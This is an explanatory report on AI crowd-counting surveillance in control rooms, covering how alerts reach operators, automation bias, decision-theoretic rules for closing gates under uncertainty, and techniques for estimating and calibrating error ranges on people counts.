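# AI video surveillance and its operators: trust, automated decisions and the disclosure of uncertainty

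## What an AI surveillance system shows its operator

AI video surveillance uses trained image-recognition software to analyse live footage from security cameras. The software may count the people in an area, raise an alert about something such as an abandoned bag, or compare faces with a watch list. A human operator in a control room usually decides what to do about the result.

Control rooms add AI software because they have far more cameras than people to watch them. The French railway company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people watching them, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a French trial of such software. *See no evil*, a review of the operator's task by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, describes rooms with up to 50 screens and single operators responsible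 for as many as 175 cameras. In laboratory studies, people already do noticeably worse when they watch four scenes at once.

An overstretched operator can miss crowds. In October 2022, a crush in a narrow alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, killed 159 people. Lee (2026) reports in *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures* that four years later the city had 361 cameras measuring crowd density in 14 nightlife districts over Halloween.

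All AI surveillance software makes errors, and a system can show its output with or without an indication of how large those errors may be. Anyone who buys, runs or regulates such a system needs to know whether operators make better decisions when they see that indication.

### From the camera to the screen

The French trial covered about thirty events in 2024, including the Paris Olympics, and used about 800 cameras at its peak. As is usual in such systems, cameras supplied the video, servers stored and analysed it, and operators watched at workstations. The software companies had trained their models on short clips labelled with the right answer, and the models did not keep learning from the live video.

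A model can count the people in a video frame in two main ways. A detector marks each person it finds with a box, an outline or a point on the head, and the number of marks is the count. A density map is an image in which each pixel holds an estimated fraction of a person, and the sum over any part of the map is the count for that part (Oh, Olsen and Ramamurthy, 2019, *Crowd Counting with Decomposed Uncertainty*). With a density map, the model doesn't have to find every person, which helps where people block one another from view. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) compared several set-ups on 11 hand-labelled image patches. Using a detector for the sparse areas and a density method for the fuller ones gave the smallest average error at every crowd level except the sparsest.

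A crowd count can depend on the choice of model more than an operator would guess. AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026), in *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, ran three current models on the same eight videos of Hajj pilgrims. For every 100 people in the human count, the model that draws boxes counted 28, the one that draws outlines counted 54, and the one that marks heads counted 214. None of the three had been trained on Hajj footage, with its steep camera angles and near-identical white clothing, so this is a hard case. Still, an operator using any one of them would have seen a single, ordinary-looking number.

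During setup, technicians draw a zone on each camera's picture and enter an alert threshold for it. The software then divides the estimated number of people in the zone by its area. If the model estimates 460 people in a zone of 100 square metres, the density is 4.6 people per square metre. In the French trial, a typical density alert required more than ten people at over five per square metre, and Seoul's threshold is five to six. With a threshold of five, the software sends no alert at 4.6, but if the estimate rises to 510 people, or 5.1 per square metre, it sends a message to the operator's workstation.

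The alert message can be very short. In the French trial, it gave the camera, date, time and type of event, but no count, and nothing on the picture marked what had triggered the alert. An SNCF operator then opened the live image, checked neighbouring cameras if necessary, and worked out the reason unaided. At RATP, the Paris transport company, staff in a separate room checked alerts first and passed those that seemed real on to the security control post, which decided whether to send someone.

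### Display, alert, action

Systems differ in how much they leave to the operator. Some of them display a number and stop there. Around a street of cafés in the Seongdong district of Seoul, 60 cameras measure people per square metre, and kiosks and display boards show the result live, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seongdong-gu Introduces Smart Crowd Management System for Year-End and New Year Period*. (The same cameras also send alerts to the district's safety room, so one installation can work at two levels.)

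Other systems raise an alert that a human must check, as the law required in the French trial. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, lists the eight events that the software could report, from abandoned objects to excessive crowd density. Authorised staff checked each alert, accepted or rejected it, and only then decided whether to call anyone.

At the third level, the software triggers an action itself. In the early hours of 29 October 2023, with about 50,000 people in Seoul's Hongdae club district, display boards and loudspeakers connected to the crowd system issued warnings directly to people in the street, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae*. The operator of Seoul's World Cup Stadium has announced a system with four alert tiers that automatically displays evacuation warnings on the scoreboards when a dangerous bottleneck forms,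 according to The Korea Times' *Seoul to deploy AI technology to monitor expressways, crowded stadiums*. Since nobody at the moment of action could use an error range, the person who needs it is whoever sets the tiers.

Even where a person makes the final decision, the software has already filtered what they see. Smart City Korea (2024), a government site, promotes monitoring in which staff look only at footage with a detected incident. In France, SNCF and RATP each analysed at most 300 streams at a time, a small share of their cameras. A minimum delay between alerts, 30 seconds at RATP, suppresses repeats from the same zone. A detector also ignores any possible person whose score falls below a cut-off. AlYabis and colleagues set this cut-off at 0.10 for their box-drawing model because the default of 0.25 discarded many real people in dense frames. People choose all these settings in advance,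 and the software then applies them to every frame.

The alert threshold probably matters most. At the Cannes film festival the French software reported no excessive density, which the Comité d'évaluation attributes to the high thresholds in use. Having a human check every alert protects people against false alarms, but it does not help with a crowd that the software put at 4.6 people per square metre when the true density was 5.3, because the operator receives no alert to check.

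RATP and SNCF differed on how much of the software's analysis operators should see. Technicians could view the software's markings on the picture during set-up, and RATP would have liked its operators to see them too. SNCF preferred its staff to judge the image without influence from the software. Both preferences are reasonable, and the same disagreement arises over showing error ranges, because anything added to the screen also influences the operator.

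### Estimates, ranges and scores

A point estimate is a single number given without its likely error, such as an arrival time of 18:40 in a navigation app. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. If a drive takes between 25 and 40 minutes on nineteen days out of twenty, that range is a 95% interval. For the number of people in the concourse, the interval might be 380 to 540.

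A confidence score is a number that software attaches to an output to show how likely that output is to be right, as when a plant-recognition app labels a photograph "oak, 92%". Calibration is the match between stated and actual reliability. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Software is often poorly calibrated. As Oh and colleagues point out, a model's 95% interval may contain the true value much less than 95% of the time, and a bad interval looks the same on a screen as a good one. Calibration alone also doesn't make an interval useful. An estimate of "between 0 and 10,000 people" is almost always right but too wide to help anyone.

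"Weapon, 87%" and "460 people, give or take 80" express different kinds of uncertainty. A weapon is either present or absent, and if the score is calibrated, 87 of every 100 alerts with that score show a weapon and the other 13 are wrong. A count of 460 is almost certainly not exact, since the true number may be 447 or 482, but operators don't need an exact count. They need to know how far off it could be, which requires a range in people. "460 people, 87% confident" is therefore meaningless without a margin.

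An interval for the number of people in a zone can be converted into the probability that the crowd exceeds a threshold. In the 100-square-metre zone, a threshold of five people per square metre amounts to 500 people. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval of 380 to 540 extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the estimate of 460, so one standard deviation is about 41 people. The threshold is 40 people, or 0.98 standard deviations, above the estimate, and the chance that the true count exceeds it is about 16%. Because the estimate is below the threshold, a system that displays only alerts shows the operator nothing at that moment. An operator who sees only "16% chance of overcrowding", however, cannot tell whether 300 or 460 people are standing there.

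An operator also cannot get a range for the count from the scores of the individual detections, because the people the model missed have no score. In the Hajj videos, neighbouring pilgrims merged into single outlines as the crowd grew denser, and the count from the outline-drawing model fell as the true number rose, with a correlation of −0.89. AlYabis and colleagues conclude that neither that model's count nor its confidence can indicate how dense a scene is.

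*CrowdCue* (2026) feeds coloured heat maps of crowd density to an image-and-language model. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it, with red for dense and blue for sparse. The rescaling keeps the pattern but loses the absolute numbers, so red marks the most crowded part of that picture, which may or may not be dangerously crowded.

### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance is how the operator acts on an output, whether by following it, checking it or setting it aside. Over-trust means relying on an output more than its accuracy warrants. Operators can also rely on an output too little, since people who have seen an algorithm fail sometimes reject its advice even when it performs better than they do.

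Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the available evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In a 1992 flight-simulator study of errors of commission, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine during a fire on the checklist's incorrect recommendation, while 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. Errors of omission are the main concern in crowd counting, for the reason given above.

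Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also distinguish weak and strong forms of automation bias by what the person knew. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at contrary evidence that is easily available, as when an operator sends a team to an "abandoned object" without opening the video. In the strong form, people have taken in the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway, as when an operator sees a packed passage on the screen but does nothing because the software reports a density below the threshold.

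An example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulator. In the simpler cases, wrong computer advice raised errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. An example of the strong form is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and overturned 38 that had been right.

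An expert who doubts her own eye may be behaving sensibly when she defers to a usually reliable system, even if it turns out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. That seems right as a definition, but it makes single cases hard to judge. The pathologists' switching produced 29 gains and 38 losses, so it did slightly more harm than good, but it was far from blind obedience. A trust game offers clearer evidence. Among players who had judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect.

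Both forms of bias assume that the person could realistically have used the contrary evidence. An operator with 175 cameras who misses a crowd on one of them is overloaded, and calling this bias would wrongly blame the operator.

A wide range next to a count might counter the weak form by prompting the operator to open the picture, and the strong form by giving the operator grounds to believe the picture over the count. In the earlier studies that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, automation bias tends to be stronger when users get no indication of confidence for each case, which suggests that disclosure could help. But a range takes time to read, and an operator who sees that the output is uncertain may dismiss a correct alert. Oh and colleagues wrote that stating the uncertainty "can lead to a more informed decision", but they tested their method on benchmark images. The central question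 is whether disclosing uncertainty leads control-room operators to catch more dangerous crowding, or to send staff out unnecessarily less often, than a bare number or alert would.

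## When uncertainty should change a decision

Suppose an operator controls the gate into the 100-square-metre zone from the earlier example, where the safe limit is 500 people and the software estimates 460. Closing the gate unnecessarily delays people and may cause a queue outside, while leaving it open when the zone is overcrowded lets a dangerous crowd grow. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives a rule for weighing these two mistakes.

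### When to close the gate

Let p be the probability that more than 500 people are in the zone. If the operator closes the gate, the closure is needless with probability 1 − p, so its average cost over many such decisions is (1 − p) × C(false closure). If the operator leaves the gate open, the average cost is p × C(missed overcrowding). Closing is the cheaper choice when

p × C(missed overcrowding) > (1 − p) × C(false closure),

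which rearranges to

p > C(false closure) / (C(false closure) + C(missed overcrowding)).

If missing an overcrowded zone is 20 times as harmful as closing a gate needlessly, the operator should close the gate whenever the probability of overcrowding is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Most closures near that threshold will be needless, which is acceptable because a miss is so much more harmful.

If the software's errors follow the same bell curve as before, with the standard deviation rounded to 40 people, p is about 16%, so the operator should close the gate. If a needless closure counts as a loss of 1 unit, the average loss is 0.84 units from closing the gate and 3.17 from leaving it open. An operator who saw only the estimate of 460 might leave the gate open, because 460 is less than 500.

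The operator doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a needless closure. At a probability of 16%, closing is better as long as a miss is more than 5.3 times as bad. Waiting for the estimate itself to pass 500 means waiting for a probability of 50%, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Meteorologists have used a similar rule since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L, and who should pay when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. (This matches the gate rule if the cost of a miss is L minus the C saved by not acting.) Published estimates of the ratio include 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so the gate's 0.048 is not unusual. When Richardson evaluated five-day rain forecasts, a yes/no forecast had no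 value for users with ratios below 0.2, while probabilities helped a much wider range of users.

A confidence score can mislead in the same way as a bare count. In the gate example, the software could truthfully display "below the limit, 84% confident", which sounds like a reason to leave the gate open. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) separates doubt about a prediction from the consequences of using it. The test case was software that screens wearable-sensor data for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In a simplified cost model, the minimum probability that justified follow-up was 38%, 29% or 22%, depending on the patient's assumed risk of stroke.

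### What a range adds to a safety margin

A venue could get much of the benefit without showing its operators a range. If the standard deviation is always 40, p passes 4.8% when the estimate reaches 433, so the instruction "close the gate at 433" is always right. Operators benefit from a range when the error varies, for example with lighting or crowding. If the standard deviation drops to 20, the gate can stay open until the estimate reaches 467.

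Suppose the standard deviation is 20 in half of the frames with an estimate of 460, and 40 in the other half. An operator who treats 460 as exact leaves the gate open every time, at an average cost of 1.81. An operator who knows only the overall mixture faces an average p of 9.1% and always closes, at a cost of 0.91. An operator who sees the correct standard deviation for each frame closes only in the less certain half, at a cost of 0.65. In this example, the safety margin accounts for most of the improvement, and disclosure then avoids needless closures, which cuts the remaining cost by 29%.

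The operator may also know something that the software does not. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a calibrated probability is all an ideal decision maker needs if they have no other relevant information. If they do have other information, following the probability mechanically can produce worse decisions. Suppose a steward reports that people are moving freely, and such a report is five times as likely when the zone is below the limit as when it is above. The report lowers p from 16% to 3.6%, and the gate can stay open. An operator who sees only "460" cannot tell how much weight to give the steward's report. The calculation would be wrong if the extra evidence came from the same video image, because the software has already used that image.

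### When the range is wrong

If the software overstates its precision and reports a standard deviation of 20 when the true figure is 40, p appears to be 2.3% instead of 16%, and the operator leaves the gate open. This is the same mistake as with the bare number, at the same average cost of 3.17, so a badly calibrated range can mislead as much as no range. It does more harm than no range if a cautious operator with only the bare number would have closed the gate.

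Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains why medical models that understate risk can do worse than treating every patient. Similarly, always closing the gate at an estimate of 460 would give a loss of 0.84, about a quarter of the loss from trusting the false range. Exaggerated uncertainty can lead to closing the gate unnecessarily. With an estimate of 400 and a true standard deviation of 40, p is 0.6% and the gate should stay open, but a reported standard deviation of 80 makes p appear to be 11%.

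A range can also be the right width but in the wrong place. *Statistics and Visualizations for Assessing Class Size Uncertainty* (Beauxis-Aussalet, 2019) describes software that counts reef fish on underwater video and counts the same fish twice if it loses track of it between frames. A crowd counter that misses people hidden behind others counts too few. If its counts are 20 people too low on average, the bell curve should be centred on 480, and p is 31%.

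Developers can correct a consistent error if they have records of earlier errors. If zones with a stated 2% risk turn out to be overcrowded 16% of the time, the software can display 16% instead. In Bench's experiment, recalibration reduced the average gap between stated and actual reliability from 8.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Such corrections may fail under domain shift, when new data differ from the data used to make the correction. When Bench added random noise to the signals, calibration deteriorated, and false positives rose from 409 to 3,746 among 15,377 results.

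### Alerts about rare events

An alert reduces the estimate to two states, on or off. Signal detection theory distinguishes four outcomes. An alert is a hit if the zone is overcrowded and a false alarm if it is not. The absence of an alert is a miss if the zone is overcrowded and a correct rejection if it is not.

The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the software can tell the two situations apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence it requires before it sends an alert. In a crowd system, the criterion is the alert threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the standard formula for sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Software that detects 95% of overcrowded moments and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe ones has a d′ of 1.64 + 2.05, or about 3.7. When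 technicians change the threshold to reduce misses, false alarms increase, and vice versa, but the sensitivity stays the same.

How often an alert is right also depends on the base rate. Suppose the zone is overcrowded in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The table compares the software above with the same software at a stricter threshold.

| Per 100,000 checks | 95% hits, 2% false alarms | 73% hits, 0.1% false alarms |
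|---|---:|---:|
| Overcrowded moments detected | 95 | 73 |
| Overcrowded moments missed | 5 | 27 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.5% | 42% |
| Cost if every alert closes the gate | 2,098 | 640 |

Never closing the gate would cost 2,000 units, 20 for each of the 100 overcrowded moments. At the more sensitive setting, closing the gate on every alert is therefore slightly worse than ignoring the software. In general, according to Hoessly, acting on every alert is better than never acting only if the share of alerts that are real exceeds the decision threshold. Here, 4.5% of alerts are real, just below the threshold of 4.8%.

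A human check can reverse the ranking of the two settings. If operators check every alert and always judge correctly, the sensitive setting is better as long as one check is less than about 0.23 times as bad as a needless closure. Opening a live image almost certainly meets that condition. *Unblinking Eyes*, an ethical analysis of automated CCTV, distinguishes false positives that a later stage can filter out from those that lead to action against someone. It applies the distinction to a behaviour-screening programme at US airports. Between 2004 and 2008, officers observed about two billion passengers, selected 151,943 for further screening, interviewed 14,104 and had 1,083 arrested, none for terrorism. The burden on an innocent passenger rose sharply at the interview stage.

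But operators do not always judge correctly, and low base rates make it harder for them to stay attentive. At the sensitive setting, silence is wrong about once in 20,000 checks, so an operator learns that a quiet screen is safe and may stop looking at the pictures. This over-trust lets the five missed crowds go unnoticed. About 21 of every 22 alerts are false, so the same operator may also start dismissing alerts out of habit. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, note that as events become rarer, alerts become less trustworthy and silence becomes more trustworthy.

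New operators may instead over-trust the alerts if they read "95% detection" as a 95% chance that an alert is real. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes the same mistake with a medical test. If one person in 1,000 has a disease and the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it.

When operators cannot check alerts, the rational policy is to act on all of them or none, depending on whether the share of real ones exceeds the threshold. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which many people instead acted on roughly the same share of alerts as they believed to be real. An operator who believed that 4.5% of alerts were real would then act on about 4.5% of them, and so ignore about 91 of the 95 crowds the system detected.

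Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out what a forecaster should do if false alarms make people stop listening. In their fable, a wolf attack is ten times as bad for the villagers as running up the hill. The boy should therefore cry wolf at a probability of 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings may be false. If villagers comply less as false alarms accumulate, he should wait for a higher probability. In the simplest version of the model, the best threshold for a precaution that is very little burden is 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. The result depends on how quickly compliance falls, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood.

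They prefer to give people the probability and let them decide. An operator at the gate who sees "16%" knows that about five in six such closures will be needless, and so has less reason to think the software is broken each time one is.

### Objections to telling the operator

Extra information can never harm an ideal decision maker on average, because they can ignore it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) proves this in a general form. The arguments against disclosure start from the fact that real operators have little time and can lose their jobs over a mistake.

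Often the range does not change which action is best. With an estimate of 300, the gate should stay open whether the standard deviation is 40 or 80, and with an estimate of 620 it should close in both cases. A display could therefore show the range only when the estimate is near the limit. The range affects more decisions if operators have less disruptive options than closing the gate. Suppose that checking the neighbouring cameras does a tenth as much harm as a needless closure and settles the question. Checking is the best choice whenever p is between 0.5% and 90%. With a standard deviation of 40, that covers estimates from 397 to 551, and with a standard deviation of 20, from 448 to 526.

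Lack of time is a more practical objection, since nobody watching dozens of screens can work out probabilities. The software can do the arithmetic and display a graded alert, such as "possible" or "likely" overcrowding. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people who were also doing a tracking task, and found that the alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their load. However, an operator who sees only "likely" cannot properly combine it with a steward's report. A graded alert with the range one click away seems a reasonable compromise.

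Blame may distort the decision even when there is time. An operator who expects to be prosecuted over a missed crowd, but never criticised for a needless closure, may treat a miss as 1,000 times worse. The threshold then falls to 0.1%, and with a standard deviation of 40 the operator closes the gate when the estimate reaches 376. With a standard deviation of 20, the same operator could wait until 438. The range matters more to an operator this cautious, since the difference is 62 people, compared with 33 when a miss is treated as 20 times worse.

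Managers can correct the distortion itself by setting the cost ratio in advance and judging operators by what they knew at the time. Hullman and colleagues defend this standard with the example of a doctor who correctly concludes from an image that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, although the patient turns out to have psoriasis. An inquiry into a fatal crush may be less forgiving of an operator who left a gate open when the stated risk was 3%, a problem that decision theory does not solve.

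Disclosure can also shift responsibility onto the operator. A supplier whose software displayed "380 to 540" can later say that it gave a warning, although the operator could not work out what to do from the range alone. Jovchevski and colleagues associate failing to consult readily available evidence with negligence, and a range on the screen is readily available. But a charge of negligence would be unfair to an operator who has more screens than one person can check.

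Hiding the range would not protect the operator much, since people would still ask why the gate was open when the true count was 540. It would be fairer to hold the supplier responsible for calibration, the venue for the cost ratio and staffing, and the operator for applying the agreed rule and checking the picture when there is time. The objection is a good one if there is no agreed rule.

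## How a people count gets an error range, and how often the range is right

The gate example used a standard deviation of 40 people. Developers have to estimate this figure because counting software cannot measure its own error. They can alter the model slightly and see how much its count changes, or compare its counts with hand counts of similar pictures. The most reliable ranges depend on hand counts, but even those ranges can be badly wrong when the hand-counted pictures differ from what the operator's camera shows.

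### Where counting errors come from

In a packed passage, a camera may capture only part of a person's head, or nothing of someone standing behind a taller person. Perspective also makes counting harder, because a person close to the camera fills many times more pixels than one at the far end of a square.

Density-map models are sensitive to perspective because of how developers train them. Annotators mark each head in the training pictures with a dot, software spreads each dot into a small blur whose pixels sum to one, and the model learns to reproduce the blurred map. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of counting methods, describes a "scale problem" in which models trained with blurs of a fixed size count too many or too few people when their apparent size varies.

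In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues used one model to count the crowd in a very high-resolution panorama of the 2017 US presidential inauguration at five zoom levels. The total rose from 17,907 people at the lowest magnification to 199,946 at the highest, and no two of the five 90% intervals overlap. Each interval allowed for uncertainty at its own zoom level, but not for doubt about which level to use. At high magnification, the model probably added small false counts in many image tiles that contained nobody. The true number is unknown, but Oh and colleagues found both extremes implausible. Choosing the zoom separately for each region gave them 48,326 ± 7,477.

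Software also counts people who are not there. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (Chen, Xia and Wang, 2026) shows density maps in which background texture or lighting produces false patches of crowd.

The hand counts contain mistakes too. UCF-QNRF, a widely used test collection, has about 1.25 million dots marking heads in 1,535 pictures, and an annotator facing thousands of tiny heads can easily overlook some. The model learns to reproduce these mistakes, and researchers then score it against counts that contain similar ones.

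Researchers divide the uncertainty in a people count into two kinds. Data uncertainty comes from the picture. If glare hides part of a square, for example, more training will not reveal who is standing there. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the training. A venue can reduce data uncertainty by adding a second camera, and model uncertainty by training the model on hand-labelled pictures from its own cameras. Dense crowds tend to increase both kinds, although Oh and colleagues found low data uncertainty in a picture of a full stadium, where the tiered seats left most heads visible.

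*Automated Pest Counting in Water Traps through Active Robotic Stirring* (2025) addresses occlusion more directly, using a robot to stir the trap and bring hidden insects into view. It argues that the uncertainty of a count should also reflect how densely the objects overlap.

### The first ranges for crowd counts

Oh and colleagues described their 2019 method as the first to quantify uncertainty in neural-network crowd counting. They used a bootstrap ensemble, a group of models trained on different random samples of the same data. The models disagree where the data leave the answer uncertain. Ten complete networks would have been slow, so they built one shared network with ten separate output layers, each trained on its own sample. An eleventh output estimated the noise in each pixel. They calculated the variance of the prediction by adding that noise to the spread among the ten outputs.

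They then used hand counts to correct the widths of the intervals. For each picture in a validation set kept out of training, they subtracted the estimate from the hand count and divided the result by the stated standard deviation. If 5% of the results are below −3 and 5% are above 2.5, a 90% interval should run from 3 standard deviations below the estimate to 2.5 above it. The correction works even if the model is more likely to miss people than to count people who aren't there.

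On three sets of test pictures, the corrected 90% intervals contained the hand count 90.7%, 91.5% and 89.0% of the time. With 182 to 334 pictures in each set, chance alone could explain these differences from 90%, so the calibration is about as good as it could be. But the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures.

Ranjan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Sample Selection for Crowd Counting*, trained a network to predict a bell curve for each pixel of the density map, with a mean and a variance. Annotators can supply the right density but not the right variance, so the network has to learn the variance from a penalty for each prediction:

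log(standard deviation) + (error)² / (2 × variance)

If the error is 10, the penalty is 3.6 when the network predicts a standard deviation of 5, 2.8 when it predicts 10, and 3.7 when it predicts 40. The penalty is therefore lowest when the predicted standard deviation matches the network's typical error.

To test the variances, Ranjan and colleagues removed the most uncertain pixels first and checked how quickly the remaining error fell. They compared this with the ideal order, which removes the pixels with the largest errors first. The gap to the ideal was 0.07 for the predicted variance and 0.25 for Monte Carlo dropout (explained below), so the predicted variance was much better at showing where the errors were. The test only assesses the ranking of pixels, so it would give the same result if every stated standard deviation were ten times too small. Ranjan and colleagues did not check how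 often an interval contained the true count.

Vandoni, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle (2019), in *Evaluating Crowd Density Estimators via Their Uncertainty Bounds*, used belief functions instead. An ordinary probability divides 100% between "head" and "not a head", while a belief function can also assign part of it to "either", which represents ignorance. They ran their network ten times with random parts switched off, and where one run differed strongly from the others, they moved more of its belief to "either". After combining the runs, they added up the belief in "head" to get a lower bound on the count, and also added the belief in "either" to get an upper bound. For one small patch of a Hajj crowd, the estimate was 12.01 heads, with bounds of 10.4 and 13.6.

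These bounds have no built-in probability of containing the true count. Developers adjust a setting until the true count falls outside the bounds as rarely as they want, which makes the bounds wider. Vandoni and colleagues had only 35 training pictures, so their results are weak evidence about other crowds. In their plots, the estimates were better over large areas than small ones, because overcounts in one place partly cancelled undercounts in another.

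### Adding a range to an existing counter

A venue that already has counting software may not want to replace it. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) studies a way to add an error range to a trained network without retraining it.

Dropout was originally a training technique. At each training step, the software switches off some of the network's units at random, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. In Monte Carlo dropout, developers leave this switching on during use, and the software analyses the same picture many times with different units off each time. The mean of the results is the estimate, and their variance is a measure of model uncertainty. Oh and colleagues tried this for crowd counting but could not get satisfactory intervals from it.

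In dropout injection, developers randomly switch off units in a network that was trained without dropout. Such a network handles the loss of units poorly, so switching off too many makes the counts worse. If very few are switched off, the runs hardly differ and the uncertainty looks tiny. For crowd counting, Ledda and colleagues had to keep the share of switched-off units between 0.1% and 1%.

They therefore rescale the variance. On validation pictures with known answers, they compute

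C = mean of (squared error / variance)

and multiply every variance by C, which multiplies every standard deviation by the square root of C. Suppose the count for a typical picture varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4, but the typical error is 40. The ratio is 1,600/16, so C is 100, and each standard deviation becomes ten times as large. The runs still determine which pictures get wider ranges than others, while the hand counts determine how wide the ranges are overall. Ledda and colleagues choose the share of switched-off units and C together, because the best share without rescaling is often not the best share with it.

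The interval is then

mean ± z × standard deviation

where z is 1.645 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. (A preprint by Ledda and colleagues printed the variance in place of the standard deviation, and the accepted version corrects this. With a standard deviation of 40, the misprint would turn a margin of 78 people into one of 3,136.)

To check the intervals, Ledda and colleagues drew a calibration curve. They computed intervals at many stated levels, such as 10% and 20%, and plotted how often each contained the true value. For a perfectly calibrated method, the curve is a straight diagonal. The miscalibration area is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal. It is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 in the worst case, when the intervals always or never contain the true value.

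They tested the method on footage from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), a data set called Mall, and three camera views from a surveillance data set called PETS. Rescaling the variances made them fit the errors much better overall. The miscalibration area still exceeded 0.3 in most cases, which means that the intervals' stated confidence differed from how often they contained the true count by more than 30 percentage points on average. A 30-point gap would mean, for example, that an 80% interval contains the true count only half the time.

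C can leave calibration this poor because it is an average, which a few bad predictions can dominate. If nine predictions have a ratio of 1 and a tenth has a ratio of 91, C is 10, and the intervals for the first nine become more than three times as wide as they should be.

As a further adjustment, Ledda and colleagues raised or lowered the factor until the gaps above and below the diagonal cancelled out, which brought the curve much closer to the diagonal on all five data sets. The adjusted ranges look usable, although the gaps can cancel out while some levels are still too confident and others too cautious. The tests also used an old network, from 2016, whose average error on the crowded ShanghaiTech A pictures was 110 people, compared with 65 for the network of Oh and colleagues.

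In some places without pedestrians, the network predicted isolated patches of low crowd density, and the uncertainty maps showed high uncertainty there. Ledda and colleagues suggest that software could use this uncertainty to delete such patches from the count automatically, but they left this for later work.

Ledda and colleagues write that intervals let surveillance operators make more informed decisions and increase their trust in the system. They tested no operators, so this is a hypothesis. More trust is also not clearly a benefit, because most of the intervals did not deserve much trust before the further adjustment.

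Unlike the miscalibration area, the Winkler score also rewards narrow ranges. *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (2026) uses a scaled form of it for pedestrian forecasts at special events. If an interval contains the true value, its score is its width, and lower scores are better. If a 95% interval misses the true value, the standard formula adds 40 points to the width for each person it is off by. With 500 people present, an interval from 380 to 540 scores 160. The narrower interval from 440 to 480 misses by 20 people and scores 840.

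### From pixels to a total

A density map has an uncertainty for each pixel, but the operator needs one for the whole zone. In *Trustworthy AI in Video Surveillance*, Ledda, Putzu and colleagues work on a crowd-counting prototype for police control rooms and officers' tablets. They calculate the zone's uncertainty by adding up the variances of its pixels, and note that the same method can give a range for any part of the picture.

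Adding variances is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that an overcount in one place says nothing about the error in another. Take 100 small zones, each with a standard deviation of 2 people. If the errors are independent, the variance of the total is 100 × 4 = 400, and the standard deviation is 20. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, every pair adds to the variance as well:

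100 × 4 + 100 × 99 × 0.3 × 4 = 12,280

The standard deviation is then about 111. A 95% interval would need a margin of 217 people, but the independent calculation gives 39.

Errors within one picture are very likely correlated. Dusk affects every part of the scene, and a model that misses people in white clothing misses them throughout the picture. Neighbouring pixels are correlated by construction, because the blur for one head covers several of them.

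Rescaling with C does not work for every area, because the right factor depends on the area's size. If developers fit the factor on the total for all 100 zones, they correctly multiply the independent standard deviation by about 5.5. Applied to a single zone, the same factor turns a correct standard deviation of 2 into 11. For a block of ten zones, the right factor would be about 1.9. A range calibrated for the whole picture can therefore be far too wide for the one passage an operator is worried about, while one calibrated on small patches will be too narrow for the whole square.

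Oh and colleagues added the margins of the inauguration panorama's three camera views directly, as if all the errors rose and fell together. For the lowest zoom level this gave ±2,760, while treating the errors as independent would have given about ±1,910. Vandoni and colleagues also add their bounds directly across pixels. Because errors partly cancel over large areas, direct addition tends to make ranges too wide.

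With dropout or an ensemble, developers can avoid both assumptions by computing a total for each run and measuring how much the totals vary. This captures errors that differ from run to run, but no method based on disagreement between runs can detect a mistake that every run makes. Developers can find such mistakes only by comparing the total with a hand count.

### Ranges from past errors

Some recent systems can state a range when a user asks for one. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested the 95% intervals that image-and-language models gave on difficult counting tasks. Usually, fewer than 25% of the intervals contained the true number. The estimates were often reasonably close, but the intervals around them were far too narrow. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may do better, but any model's stated ranges need checking against known answers.

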